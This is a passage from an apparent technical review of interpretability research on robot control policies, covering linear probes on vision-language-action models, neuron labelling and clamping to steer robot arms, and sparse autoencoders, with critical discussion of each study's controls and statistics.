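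They also report that controllers with higher rank move more smoothly, as measured by jitter, the share of joint movement above 10 hertz. Across ten controllers in simulation, the rank correlation between global rank and jitter was −0.65. However, their main result shows that global rank is a poor guide, and they did not use the difference between phases for this calculation. Without the smallest plain network, the correlation is −0.62 and no longer significant, and within the two architectures it is −0.10 and +0.40. SimBa controllers had about half the jitter of plain ones in simulation, but most of that advantage also depends on the smallest plain network. Without it, the ratio of plain to SimBa jitter falls from 2.23 to 1.43.

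On a physical Spot, five SimBa controllers again moved more smoothly on average than five plain ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tommaselli and colleagues did not measure the phase difference on hardware. Smoother motion therefore appears to accompany SimBa's design, but that design differs from the plain networks in several ways, and no experiment has yet changed the phase difference alone to see whether the legs move more smoothly. The team also measured jitter and overall feature rank on ANYmal and the humanoid H1, but compared phase only on Spot. Other researchers have studied different bodies by fitting probes to humanoid and quadruped controllers and by clustering activations by body type.

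## What linear probes can read from a policy's activations

Much of the information found in walking controllers' activations, such as the robot's speed or the phase of its stride, is already in the sensor readings or follows closely from them. A quantity that no sensor measures is a harder test, because the network can represent it only by combining its inputs over time. OpenAI found an early example of such a representation in a policy controlling a robot hand.

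In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained an LSTM policy in simulation to turn a block in a five-fingered hand, varying the physics, including the block's size, between trials. Five seconds into a trial, OpenAI could predict with 80% accuracy from the policy's hidden state whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the physical hand, the LSTM policy managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory. When OpenAI kept the simulated physics fixed, policies with and without memory learned equally well, which suggests that memory mainly helps the policy adapt to an unfamiliar block.

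OpenAI took more detailed measurements in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The policy received no explicit information about the cube's size (4.9 to 6.6 centimetres), its mass, the strength of gravity or the length of the simulator's time step. The researchers summed the LSTM's hidden and cell states and trained a small network with 64 hidden units to predict from the sum whether each quantity was above or below average. This probe was nonlinear, unlike most later ones. They ran it at 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds into a trial and tested it on newly sampled values. The first predictions were close to chance. Accuracy then rose quickly, to over 80% for the cube's size but only 50% to 60% for its mass.

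The same kind of probe fails when the hand has barely touched the cube, so its later success must come from information that the network gathered while handling the cube. OpenAI suggests that mass scored low because it matters less for this task. A policy that flipped plain blocks by tossing them held more information about mass than the cube policy, which moves more deliberately. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but untested, and mass may instead be harder to infer from finger movements.

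### The robot's own state and the objects around it

For vision-language-action models, Buurmeijer and colleagues define what it means for a quantity to be readable. They call a feature $\xi$ observable at layer $\ell$ if a single map $f_\ell$, taken from an allowed class such as the linear maps, satisfies

$$f_\ell(x_\ell)=\xi(\tau)$$

for every input in a given collection. Here $x_\ell$ is the activation averaged over tokens and $\tau$ is the robot's trajectory. The map has to be the same for all inputs, since with a different map for each one, every quantity would count as observable. No real probe satisfies the equation exactly, so they score continuous quantities by

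$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\xi_i-\hat{\xi}_i)^2}{\sum_i(\xi_i-\bar{\xi})^2},$$

where $\hat{\xi}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{\xi}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. On new data the score can fall below 0.

They ran π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on data from LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another collection of real-robot demonstrations. For each quantity they report the score from the best layer. Across these combinations of model and dataset, $R^2$ was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the gripper's position and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation. Probes also classified the gripper as open or closed almost perfectly. Actions, meaning how far the gripper moves or turns next, were much harder to read. π0.5 had the highest average score for continuous quantities on both LIBERO and DROID, but not the highest score for whether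 the gripper was open or closed.

The scores for actions were about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO, while the scores for states hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on LIBERO's scripted demonstrations learn a fairly rigid mapping from state to action, which a linear probe can pick up. They add that recorded actions on real robots are noisier, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents actions less linearly. The probes covered only the backbone, and the action experts of π0 and π0.5 may contain the next action in a more readable form.

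The backbone of π0.5 receives the joint readings, so its high probe scores for robot states may largely reflect that input. OpenVLA received one camera image and no joint readings, but its position probes scored at least 0.81, so the position information must have come from the image.

Probing for object states is a better test than probing for the arm's state, because joint readings don't show where a bowl is. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, looked for facts such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the gripper holds the bowl" in a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's spatial suite. They wanted to pass these facts to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning program that could detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on a plate and inside a drawer. They recorded five successful episodes of each of the ten tasks. At each of 33 hidden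 layers, they fitted one probe for 224 statements about objects and another for 12 statements about the action, including which object the arm should move towards next.

Probe accuracy was above 90% in most layers, both for statements about objects and for statements about actions. Lu and colleagues did not find the pattern they had expected, with information about objects peaking in earlier layers and information about actions in later ones.

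Accuracy can be misleading here because Lu and colleagues removed statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did not balance the rest. A statement that is true in 3% of frames passes the filter, and a probe that always predicts "false" is right 97% of the time. Such imbalances can't explain the whole result, since the probes for the first layer did much worse than the others. But the scenes also varied very little, as Lu and colleagues point out. Apart from two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always put a bowl on the plate. A probe that recovers which task is running and how far it has got could therefore predict most of the relations even if the activations didn't represent the relations themselves.

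### How much of the task remains

The stage of a task turns out to be readable on its own. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define progress at step $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ steps as the fraction of time remaining,

$$\tau_t=1-\frac{t}{T},$$

which falls from 1 to 0. They probed a π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations of each. A linear probe on the first layer of the backbone reached an $R^2$ of 0.95.

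The high score is weak evidence that the probe measures progress on the requested task. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore distinguish weak decodability, where a probe works on data like its training data, from strong decodability, where the same probe also responds correctly to changes in the inputs that the quantity depends on. They kept the images and joint readings the same and changed only one noun in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". An arm that is about to grasp the pear has made no progress with the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed, so it appears to depend on the image alone.

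They then trained a new probe on layer 10, with the swapped instructions included in the training data and labelled as no progress. This probe does respond to the swap, but its $R^2$ on ordinary instructions is only 0.33. The same training produced almost no response to the instruction in the first five layers, a clear response from about the sixth or seventh, and a decline in the last. Information about the instruction and the image therefore seems to become jointly readable in the middle of the network. (The policy itself ignored such swaps and went for the original fruit in ten episodes out of ten.)

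Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but their own definition requires a probe that generalises to changed inputs without retraining. The second probe had been trained on exactly this kind of change, and its labels only roughly approximate true progress. A probe that detects a mismatch between the noun and the arm's target could produce the same result. The experiment shows that layer 10 contains enough information to tell the two situations apart, but not that it contains a measure of progress towards whatever goal the instruction names.

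Probes also transferred unevenly to new tasks. Those fitted to a single task had an average $R^2$ of about 0.05 on the other nine. Fitting them to three tasks raised the average to about 0.37, after which it levelled off. The best combinations of eight tasks reached about 0.85, but some combinations of every size scored below zero.

Even an imperfect progress signal can help monitor a robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the probe's estimate of how much of the task remains with the amount expected from the elapsed time. If a task usually takes 100 steps, 0.4 of it should remain at step 60, so a reading of 0.7 is 0.3 too high. The monitor raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. They tested it by adding noise, blur, colour shifts or black patches to the camera images partway through a run. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a disturbed run receives a higher alarm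 score than an ordinary one.

On kinds of disturbance that none of the detectors had trained on, the monitor scored 0.960 per episode, compared with 0.894 for SAFE-MLP, a detector that learns from labelled examples of disturbed runs. On new tasks, SAFE-MLP scored higher, with 0.917 to the monitor's 0.851. The disturbances change the probe's input as well as the robot's behaviour, so bad images may partly cause the alarm. That is acceptable in a monitor, but these results don't show how well the method would detect a robot that is stuck while its camera view is clear.

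### Predicting a change of state

All the probes on vision-language-action models so far read something about the present. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, asked whether the activations also predict what happens next. Their target was the difference between two image embeddings,

$$\Delta e_{t\to t+K}=e_{t+K}-e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the scene at step $t$, averaged over image patches, and $K$ is 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps.

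Subtracting the current value from a probe's target matters because a robot's surroundings change slowly. Suppose a gripper's height varies evenly between 10 and 30 centimetres over an episode and changes by 2 millimetres at each step. A probe that predicts the next height by copying the current one has an $R^2$ of about 0.999, although it predicts no movement at all. If the target is the change in height, copying the current height doesn't help, and any score above zero requires some information about how the gripper will move.

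Molinari and colleagues fitted probes to four of OpenVLA's layers, using 400 episodes from all four LIBERO suites. The best test scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 for predictions one step ahead and from 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. Scores improved with distance because noise makes up a larger share of a small change than of a large one. In every suite and at every distance, probes given the activations did better than probes given only the current embeddings. The middle layers worked best, and linear probes did at least as well as nonlinear ones. The advantage over the embeddings was smaller in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, and there was little evidence of it in an early checkpoint of the model.

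The paper describes the result as an implicit world model, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The robot in the recordings follows familiar routines. After closing its gripper around a bowl, it nearly always lifts the bowl next, so a probe can predict the change from the stage of the task. A world model should also give different predictions for different actions from the same starting point, which can't be tested with these recordings because they contain only one continuation of each moment.

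Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, build this requirement into their definition of a probe. The linear representation hypothesis comes from work on language models, and holds that concepts correspond to fixed directions in activation space. Jeong and colleagues argue that a fixed direction is not enough for a robot, because future quantities depend on what the robot does. They describe the physical state $x$ by a standard equation from control theory,

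$$\dot{x}=f_0(x)+\sum_i f_i(x)\,u^i,$$

where $f_0$ is how the state changes without any control and $f_i$ is the effect of the $i$-th control input $u^i$. A quantity of interest is any function $\psi(x)$ that turns the state into one number, such as the height of a mug. If $F_u(x)$ is the state after the robot has executed the action sequence $u$, and $\lambda(x)$ is the policy's activation, linear probing means that

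$$\psi(F_u(x))=\langle\lambda(x),\gamma_\psi(u)\rangle.$$

The activation describes the present state, and the direction $\gamma_\psi(u)$ along which the probe reads it depends on the planned actions.

Their example is a small vehicle with sideways position $p_y$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$. For small angles, its sideways position after time $H$ is

$$p_y(H)=p_y+\theta\int_0^H v\,dt+\int_0^H v(t)\int_0^t\omega(s)\,ds\,dt.$$

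The state contributes the three numbers $(p_y,\theta,1)$. The actions contribute the number 1, the distance driven, and a term that is large if the vehicle turns before it drives. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the vehicle's final lateral position. A vehicle that starts 0.1 metres to the left with a heading of 0.2 radians and drives one metre without turning ends up 0.3 metres to the left. Integrals like these action terms, which record how much of each input the vehicle applied and in what order, form the signature of the action sequence.

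Jeong and colleagues prove that for any finite set of quantities and any error tolerance, some activation vector of finite length allows linear probes to predict all of them within that tolerance, provided that the dynamics meet certain conditions. They construct the vector from repeated derivatives of the dynamics, but in the usual rigid-body models these derivatives do not exist when a gripper first touches an object. The theorem does not imply that training produces such a vector or that its length would be practical. They also prove that shifting the representation in a suitable direction never lowers the expected value of the probed quantity. This second result assumes an exact probe and a policy from a particular mathematical family, which they offer as an abstraction and not as a description of any existing model.

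Jeong and colleagues ran their experiment on a real model with OpenVLA-OFT and one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on two plates. From each of 404 starting states, they executed 32 different chunks of eight actions in the simulator and recorded how the mugs moved. They then fitted probes to the last layer's activations. An additive probe sums one contribution from the activations and one from the actions, so it treats a given chunk as having the same effect in every state. A bilinear probe lets that effect depend on the state. The table gives $R^2$ on held-out episodes, where $x$ and $y$ are the horizontal coordinates.

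| Quantity | Present value | Value after chunk, actions ignored | Value after chunk, actions included | Change, additive | Change, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, $x$ | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| White mug, $y$ | 0.865 | 0.821 | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.959 |
| White mug, height | 0.956 | 0.636 | 0.946 | 0.877 | 0.918 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, $x$ | 0.580 | 0.453 | 0.593 | 0.801 | 0.901 |
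| Yellow-and-white mug, $y$ | 0.814 | 0.752 | 0.846 | 0.953 | 0.979 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.965 | 0.620 | 0.959 | 0.864 | 0.923 |

Including the actions makes the largest difference for height, as one would expect for an object that the gripper may be lifting. The last two columns give the evidence about the activations themselves. The additive probe already predicts most of the change, so much of the score comes from the actions, which the probe receives directly. Letting the effect of the actions vary with the state adds a modest 0.03 to 0.10, but this gain is the part that indicates something like "the mug moves with the gripper if the gripper is holding it". Because the robot tried different actions from the same state, this is better evidence than OpenVLA's routine trajectories could provide, though it comes from a single task.

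### What the controls rule out

These scores depend heavily on how the researchers separated training data from test data. Consecutive frames of a robot video are almost identical. If frames are split at random, nearly every test frame has a neighbour a fraction of a second away in the training set, and a probe with thousands of weights can score well by matching neighbours. For a quantity that stays constant during an episode, such as the size of a cube, any feature that identifies the episode is enough to predict the value. OpenAI avoided this by testing on new environments. Lu, Bhardwaj, Jeong and their colleagues held out whole episodes, while Molinari and colleagues split their data chronologically. Buurmeijer and colleagues held out 10% of their data, and their scores would be considerably less impressive if that 10% consisted of individual frames.

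Splitting the data by episode doesn't help if the episodes are all alike. Lu and colleagues' test episodes had almost the same layout as their training episodes. The progress probe's average score dropped on unseen tasks, which shows how much a probe's score can depend on familiar tasks.

A flexible enough probe could fit any set of labels. To check for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained nonlinear probes with up to 1,024 hidden units on both true and shuffled progress labels. The probes trained on true labels did far better at every size. Molinari and colleagues ran shuffling tests on all 123 of their OpenVLA probes that had scored above zero, and every one passed. These tests rule out probes that merely fit noise, but they are easy to pass because shuffling also destroys the labels' smooth change over time. A probe on any activation that drifts steadily through an episode will therefore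 pass.

Shuffling also can't show whether the policy's own computation contributes anything. Activations are computed from the inputs, so they can't contain more information about the scene than the inputs do, but they may make that information easier to read. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the raw observations from 50 demonstrations of one task. On new episodes, its predictions were off by an average of 12 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an $R^2$ of −2,627.7, compared with 0.807 for the probe fitted to activations.

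A failure this extreme is stronger evidence of a problem with the probe than of missing information in the observations. Camera images have too many pixels for 50 demonstrations to determine the probe's weights, so its predictions on new images can be far off. A probe trained only on joint readings would be a stronger baseline, because the arm moves through similar poses in every demonstration and its pose might predict progress quite well.

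An untrained network with the same architecture would be another demanding baseline, because random weights preserve enough information about an image that a linear probe can often recover a good deal from the activations. The closest comparisons in these studies are with partly trained models. Bhardwaj and colleagues probed PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 builds on, before any robot training. It already contained a readable progress signal, but π0, base π0.5 and fine-tuned π0.5 all did substantially better. These three did about equally well, so fine-tuning on the benchmark added little. The abstract emphasises that the signal is present before robot training, while the discussion of the experiment attributes it to large-scale robot training. The results are consistent with general image training providing a rough signal that robot data then improves.

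### Readable information that the policy may not use

None of these controls shows that the policy acts on the information. In the early work, OpenAI came closest to showing this by wiping the cube policy's recurrent state during simulated trials. The next flip then took much longer, but flip times fell again as the policy kept handling the cube. This shows that the policy uses its memory, but not whether it uses the cube's size in particular, because the wipe erased everything in the recurrent state.

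Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first layer's activation along the probe's direction to raise the probe's reading of task progress by 0.2. The readings from probes on all later layers did not change, and the resulting actions did not resemble those from the later point in the demonstration. The researchers conclude that progress can be read but not steered, though they note that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift. Some other quantities can be steered, since Buurmeijer and colleagues changed π0.5's behaviour with a controller built on their probes.

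Jeong and colleagues tested whether the direction in OpenVLA-OFT's last-layer activations that best predicts the gripper's present height also controls its movement. They shifted the activation along that direction and executed the resulting actions. A shift towards "higher" lowered the gripper by a median of 4.2 millimetres relative to a shift the other way. They then computed a different direction by combining the action-dependent probe with the way the model's output module converts activations into actions. Shifts of the same size along this second direction raised the gripper by 9.8 millimetres.

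## Neurons that stand for concepts such as "slow" and "up"

Fitting a probe takes recorded activations and a quantity that the researcher has chosen in advance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues needed neither to label neurons. They read concepts directly from a policy's weights, then switched on the matching neurons to see whether the robot moved differently. They studied OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which both emit actions as tokens. (The paper often writes π0 for π0-FAST, but the original π0 has a separate action expert.)

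Häon and colleagues preferred this method to sparse autoencoders, which need a lot of data, because open robot datasets are small and unlikely to cover everything a model learned from the web. But the method examines one neuron at a time, so it can miss a concept that is spread over many neurons.

### How a neuron gets its label

Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a feedforward layer, which processes every token's vector separately. From the vector $x$ it computes a list of activations $f_1(x),\dots,f_m(x)$, one for each of its $m$ neurons. OpenVLA has 11,008 neurons per layer. The feedforward layer then multiplies the list by a weight matrix. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of that matrix, the layer's output is

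$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

The activations depend on the input, such as the robot's camera images, but the rows $w_i$, called value vectors, stay fixed. Each neuron can therefore only add its own value vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

A value vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix $W_U$ can convert it into token scores, as the logit lens does for activations:

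$$p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U w_i).$$

The tokens with the highest probabilities in $p_i$ become the neuron's label. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated each feedforward output as an update to a language model's running prediction of the next word, and also used the labelled vectors to reduce GPT-2's toxicity by almost 50%.

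Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens: "slow", "fast" and one action token. Their rows in $W_U$ are $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A neuron with value vector $(1.5,0)$ gives them scores of 3, −3 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 95%, 0.2% and 5%, so its label is "slow". A second neuron with value vector $(0,2)$ gives the action token a probability of 79%. If their activations are 0.5 and 1, the layer adds $0.5\,(1.5,0)+1\,(0,2)=(0.75,2)$ to the residual stream.

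If we hold the "slow" neuron at 10, the layer instead adds $(15,2)$, which makes "slow" far more likely but leaves the action token's score at 2. The robot only carries out action tokens, so this change could not affect it in the last layer. In an earlier layer it could, if later layers turn the push towards "slow" into different action tokens. The steering experiments test whether they do.

### What robot training changes

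Robot training teaches these models to output only action tokens, which might have erased the word-like labels. To check, Häon and colleagues randomly sampled ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers of π0-FAST and of its base model, PaliGemma. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They called the pattern semantic if it concerned meaning, and non-semantic if it followed a shallow rule, such as words starting with the same three letters.

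Interpretable vectors were about as common after robot training as before, and many showed semantic patterns. One neuron in PaliGemma's layer 14 promotes "mouse", "keyboard" and the French "clavier". In π0-FAST, a neuron in layer 15 promotes "tough", "strength" and "stronger", and one in layer 18 promotes Spanish first names such as Javier and Jorge. Häon and colleagues estimate that robot training repurposed fewer than 25% of the neurons to predict actions.

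The sample was large enough to rule out a collapse in interpretability, but too small to track individual layers. The standard error of the share of interpretable vectors is at most 4 percentage points for the 180 vectors from each model, but can reach 16 for the ten from each layer. It would also help to count how many random directions appear interpretable, since people are good at finding patterns in lists of 30 words.

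The surviving labels are weak evidence that the policy still uses the concepts. A value vector describes what a neuron does when active, but doesn't show whether the neuron ever becomes active while the robot works. Training also barely changes the value vector of a neuron that stays near zero on robot data, because the size of the update is proportional to the neuron's activation. The neuron for Spanish first names may be left over from the web data.

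Häon and colleagues also measured what share of each value vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens. The share was highest in the final layer, but it was at least a few percent in every layer of both models. They conclude that the models refine the action from the first layers onwards, with no sharp switch from processing the task to computing control. In OpenVLA, the 256 action tokens make up 0.8% of the 32,000-token vocabulary, so a few percent is more than an even spread would give. But action tokens usually replace rarely used vocabulary entries, which may have scored unusually high or low even before robot training.

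Fine-tuning on DROID mostly affected the action tokens. Häon and colleagues counted how often each token appeared in the top 100 before and after fine-tuning, and nearly all of the most significant differences involved action tokens. The base model's value vectors were spread fairly evenly over these tokens, while the fine-tuned model's were concentrated on some of them. The 200 most common tokens in DROID's instructions, which the model reads but never has to output, appeared only 1.2 times as often as before.

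Grant and colleagues applied the projection to every neuron in the backbone of π0.5 and sorted them into categories. Between the first and last layers, the share of neurons associated with motion verbs rose from 25.8% to 40.3% and the share associated with the gripper rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, while the share associated with objects fell from 22.3% to 17.7%. They interpret this as a shift from representing the visual input to representing the action to take.

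These counts depend heavily on the categories. The five reported categories together account for 97% of the neurons in the last layer, although Häon and colleagues had found vectors in a related model with no pattern, or with patterns such as first names. The sorting probably assigns most neurons to the closest robot-related category, even when none fits well. For OpenVLA-OFT, Grant and colleagues used 80 finer concepts. Of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer, 7,245 counted towards "in" and 6,727 towards "on", so at least 2,964 must have counted towards both.

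### Clamping neurons in simulation

To test whether the labelled neurons affect movement, Häon and colleagues chose a set of neurons $S$ and clamped them, which means holding their activations at a fixed value $\alpha$ throughout a rollout. This shifts the layer's output by

$$\Delta=\sum_{i\in S}\big(\alpha-f_i(x)\big)\,w_i.$$

The size of the shift varies from moment to moment because it depends on how active the neurons already were.

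The OpenVLA experiment used clusters of 10 or 20 neurons, picked by hand because their top tokens suggested fast or slow motion, and clamped them at values from 2 to 20. Each setting ran on the ten tasks of LIBERO's long suite, with ten rollouts per task. The gripper moved 27.73% farther on average with "fast" clusters than with "slow" ones, and up to 148.54% farther in some settings. These figures compare the clusters with each other, so they don't measure how far either kind changed the unsteered movement.

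All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant at $p<0.001$, but the effect sizes (Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the typical spread) ranged from −0.091 to 1.419. A value of 1.419 is a large effect, while −0.091 is close to zero and apparently in the wrong direction. In a paired test with $n$ pairs, the test statistic is roughly $d\sqrt{n}$ and must be about 3.3 in magnitude to reach $p<0.001$, so an effect as small as −0.091 needs about 1,300 pairs. Each setting had only 100 rollouts. The pairs were probably single time steps, since the project page, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision Language Action Models* (2025), describes the measure as step-wise displacement. Consecutive steps of a rollout are similar, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the significance. The effect sizes are more informative, and they suggest that clamping worked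 well in some settings and not at all in others.

Häon and colleagues also compared layers. They used an algorithm to group neurons with similar labels, then clamped the group closest to the word "up" from the early half of the network, the late half or all layers. The gripper's average displacement along the Y axis was 0.007 for early neurons, 0.086 for late ones and 0.098 for those from all layers. The difference between late and all-layer clusters was negligible ($d=-0.062$), which is unsurprising because nine of the ten neurons listed for one all-layer cluster are in the late half.

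The choice of axis is a bigger problem. In LIBERO's coordinates, y is horizontal and z is vertical. Unless Häon and colleagues relabelled the axes, this experiment shows that "up" neurons in later layers move the gripper sideways, not in the direction the label predicts.

### Low and slow on a UR5 arm

The physical tests used π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial arm absent from the model's training data, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of two tasks. For the first, they recorded 75 demonstrations of the arm putting a toy penguin into a basket, 25 each at low, medium and high carrying heights. For the second, they recorded 120 demonstrations of the arm putting a toy seal on a blue or white plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed.

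They then searched each value vector's top ten tokens for keywords, selected six neurons per concept and clamped them at 10. The keyword was "low" or "high" for the penguin task, "slow" and "safe" for slow movement, and "fast" and "risk" for fast movement. For comparison, they also ran the unchanged policy, the policy with the keywords added to the instruction ("low place penguin in basket"), and the policy with six randomly chosen neurons clamped.

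In the penguin task, each variant had ten rollouts, measured by the gripper's maximum height. Clamping the "low" cluster produced the lowest paths. Paths from clamping the "high" cluster or a random cluster resembled those of the unsteered policy. Changing the instruction had a weaker effect than clamping.

In the speed test, the arm instead executed the unsteered policy's action at every step, while the software computed the action each variant would have taken. Every variant therefore received the same camera images, which kept the comparison fair. Over ten rollouts, the "slow" cluster predicted the smallest movements, and the "fast" cluster again resembled the unsteered policy. Because the arm never executed the steered actions, the test did not show whether a robot moving at the slower pace would still have placed the seal on the plate.

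Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" had no effect because the policy's normal movement already counted as high and fast. Clamping may instead weaken movement in general, since lifting less and moving less per step are both reductions. The random cluster is evidence against this, but the experiments used the same six random neurons throughout, and a different six might have had a stronger effect. Several random clusters, matched for the size of the shift they cause, would be a better control.

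The fine-tuning data make the result easier to obtain but limit how far it generalises. Each policy had learned to carry the penguin at three heights or the seal at three speeds, and the instruction did not specify which to use. A small change in neuron activation might therefore be enough to select one of these practised movements. Häon and colleagues deliberately varied the demonstrations to test whether a neuron that stands for a concept could select behaviour that no instruction had named. The arm tests therefore don't show that "slow" neurons would slow down a policy that had practised only one speed. The simulated experiments did not add such variation, but their effects were less consistent.

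### Ambiguous labels and damaging strengths

The concepts assigned to the clamped neurons depend heavily on how a person reads the token lists. The table shows some of the top tokens for eight neurons.

| Cluster | Policy | Tokens among the neuron's highest-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Low | π0-FAST | low, high, LOW |
| Low | π0-FAST | low, medium, high |
| High | π0-FAST | high, HIGH, low |
| Slow | π0-FAST | safe, safely, safety |
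| Slow | π0-FAST | slow, slowly, four action tokens |
| Fast | π0-FAST | risk, risky, riesgo |
| Fast | π0-FAST | fast, veloce, two action tokens |
| Up | OpenVLA | up, Up, Down |

Some of the "low" and "high" neurons promote both words, so they may represent level or amount in general. Half of the "slow" cluster consists of "safe" neurons, and the experiment doesn't show which half slowed the predicted movement. The most serious problem is that some neurons promote action tokens as well as words. Clamping one of these neurons directly raises the scores of its action tokens, regardless of what the words mean. If those tokens encode small movements, the arm slows down even if no later layer uses the concept "slow". Repeating the test with the action-token part of each value vector removed would distinguish this direct effect from an effect of the concept.

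Häon and colleagues acknowledge that clusters can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector that matches "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another.

They measured displacement but not how often the steered robot finished its task, and later work suggests this omission matters. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) clamped ten motion neurons in OpenVLA to raise the gripper or speed it up, with 20 rollouts per task. These are their averages for LIBERO's long suite.

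| Clamped at | Height (m) | Success, height test | Speed (cm/s) | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not clamped | 0.832 | 58.0% | 11.3 | 58.0% |
| 5 | 0.816 | 52.5% | 11.3 | 53.5% |
| 10 | 0.817 | 51.0% | 11.1 | 44.0% |
| 20 | 0.723 | 10.0% | 12.7 | 1.5% |

At strengths of 5 and 10, the neurons barely changed height or speed. At 20, the robot nearly always failed, and the gripper was lower on average, not higher. The pattern was similar across all four suites. Average success across them fell from 71.37% to 27.37% in the height test and to 1.8% in the speed test. At strength 20, speed rose in two suites and fell in the other two.

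Babu and colleagues did not replicate the experiment exactly, because they selected neurons for a mixture of words (up, down, left, right, forward and backward), whose effects may partly cancel, while Häon and colleagues used one concept at a time. But the earlier comparison of "fast" and "slow" also included a strength of 20, so some of the extra displacement there may have come from robots that were flailing instead of working faster. Babu and colleagues' remedy is to use feedback control to adjust the strength during the rollout.

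The strongest remaining evidence is the "low" result on the UR5. Clamping six neurons chosen by their labels lowered a real arm's path, as predicted, while clamping six random neurons did not. This shows that clamping the chosen neurons can lower the path under conditions that favoured success, but not that the policy relies on them when it carries the penguin low without intervention. Testing that would require recording whether they become active in the low demonstrations, then switching them off to see whether the low paths disappear.

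### Models whose actions have no vocabulary

Even in language models, the projection assumes that vectors in the middle of the network use the same directions for the same meanings as the output layer, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls basis alignment. This assumption may not hold. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes layers as having different "dialects" and argues that some directions can steer a language model even though the logit lens can't decode them. A neuron without a readable label may therefore still affect the model's behavior, and labels from early layers should be trusted less than labels from late ones. This may also explain the weak effect of early "up" neurons in OpenVLA, since early layers may well influence direction through neurons that the projection labels wrongly.

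In π0.5, the assumption can apply only to the backbone. A backbone neuron affects movement only through the action expert's attention, and no training target requires the expert to treat a push towards "slow" as the word "slow".

The calculation isn't possible inside the expert, because its value vectors are half as long as the backbone's unembedding matrix requires. Converting them to the right length would not help, since they need not line up with any words. A researcher could instead multiply an expert's value vector by the expert's own output layer. The result would be a shift in the joint and gripper targets during one denoising pass, which might be useful but would not come with a label such as "careful".

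Grant and colleagues applied linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate labelled groups, to activations recorded from the expert's last layer during four tasks. Three directions identified the task with 71.9% accuracy, while guessing would give 25% if the tasks were equally common.

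## Sparse autoencoder features: memorised episodes and general concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations from a few dictionary features. It needs no vocabulary, so researchers can apply it to the action expert as well as to the backbone. They have studied whether these features describe manipulation in general or only particular training demonstrations, and whether the features affect the policy's actions.

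### Training a dictionary on robot data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on four layers of π0.5's backbone, four layers of its action expert and five layers of OpenVLA. They recorded activations while the models processed existing demonstrations. The recordings covered 1,693 episodes from LIBERO, 2,000 from DROID and, for OpenVLA, 428 from LIBERO's goal suite.

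At each timestep, π0.5's backbone processes several hundred image tokens and about twenty text tokens, which Swann and colleagues averaged into a single vector. They explain on the project page that they regard the timestep as the natural unit of robot data, although SAE studies of language models usually work with single tokens. They also averaged to save storage, since keeping every token of one layer for the DROID episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes.

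The averaged vectors have 2,048 numbers in the backbone and 1,024 in the expert. The dictionaries have the same number of entries, of which at most 100 (backbone) or 64 (expert) are active at once. That is small by the standards of language-model research. When Swann and colleagues tried larger dictionaries, many more entries went dead, meaning that they stopped becoming active at all. Leaving out a normalisation step, training minimises

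$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{C}+\frac{1}{32}\,\frac{\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2}{C},$$

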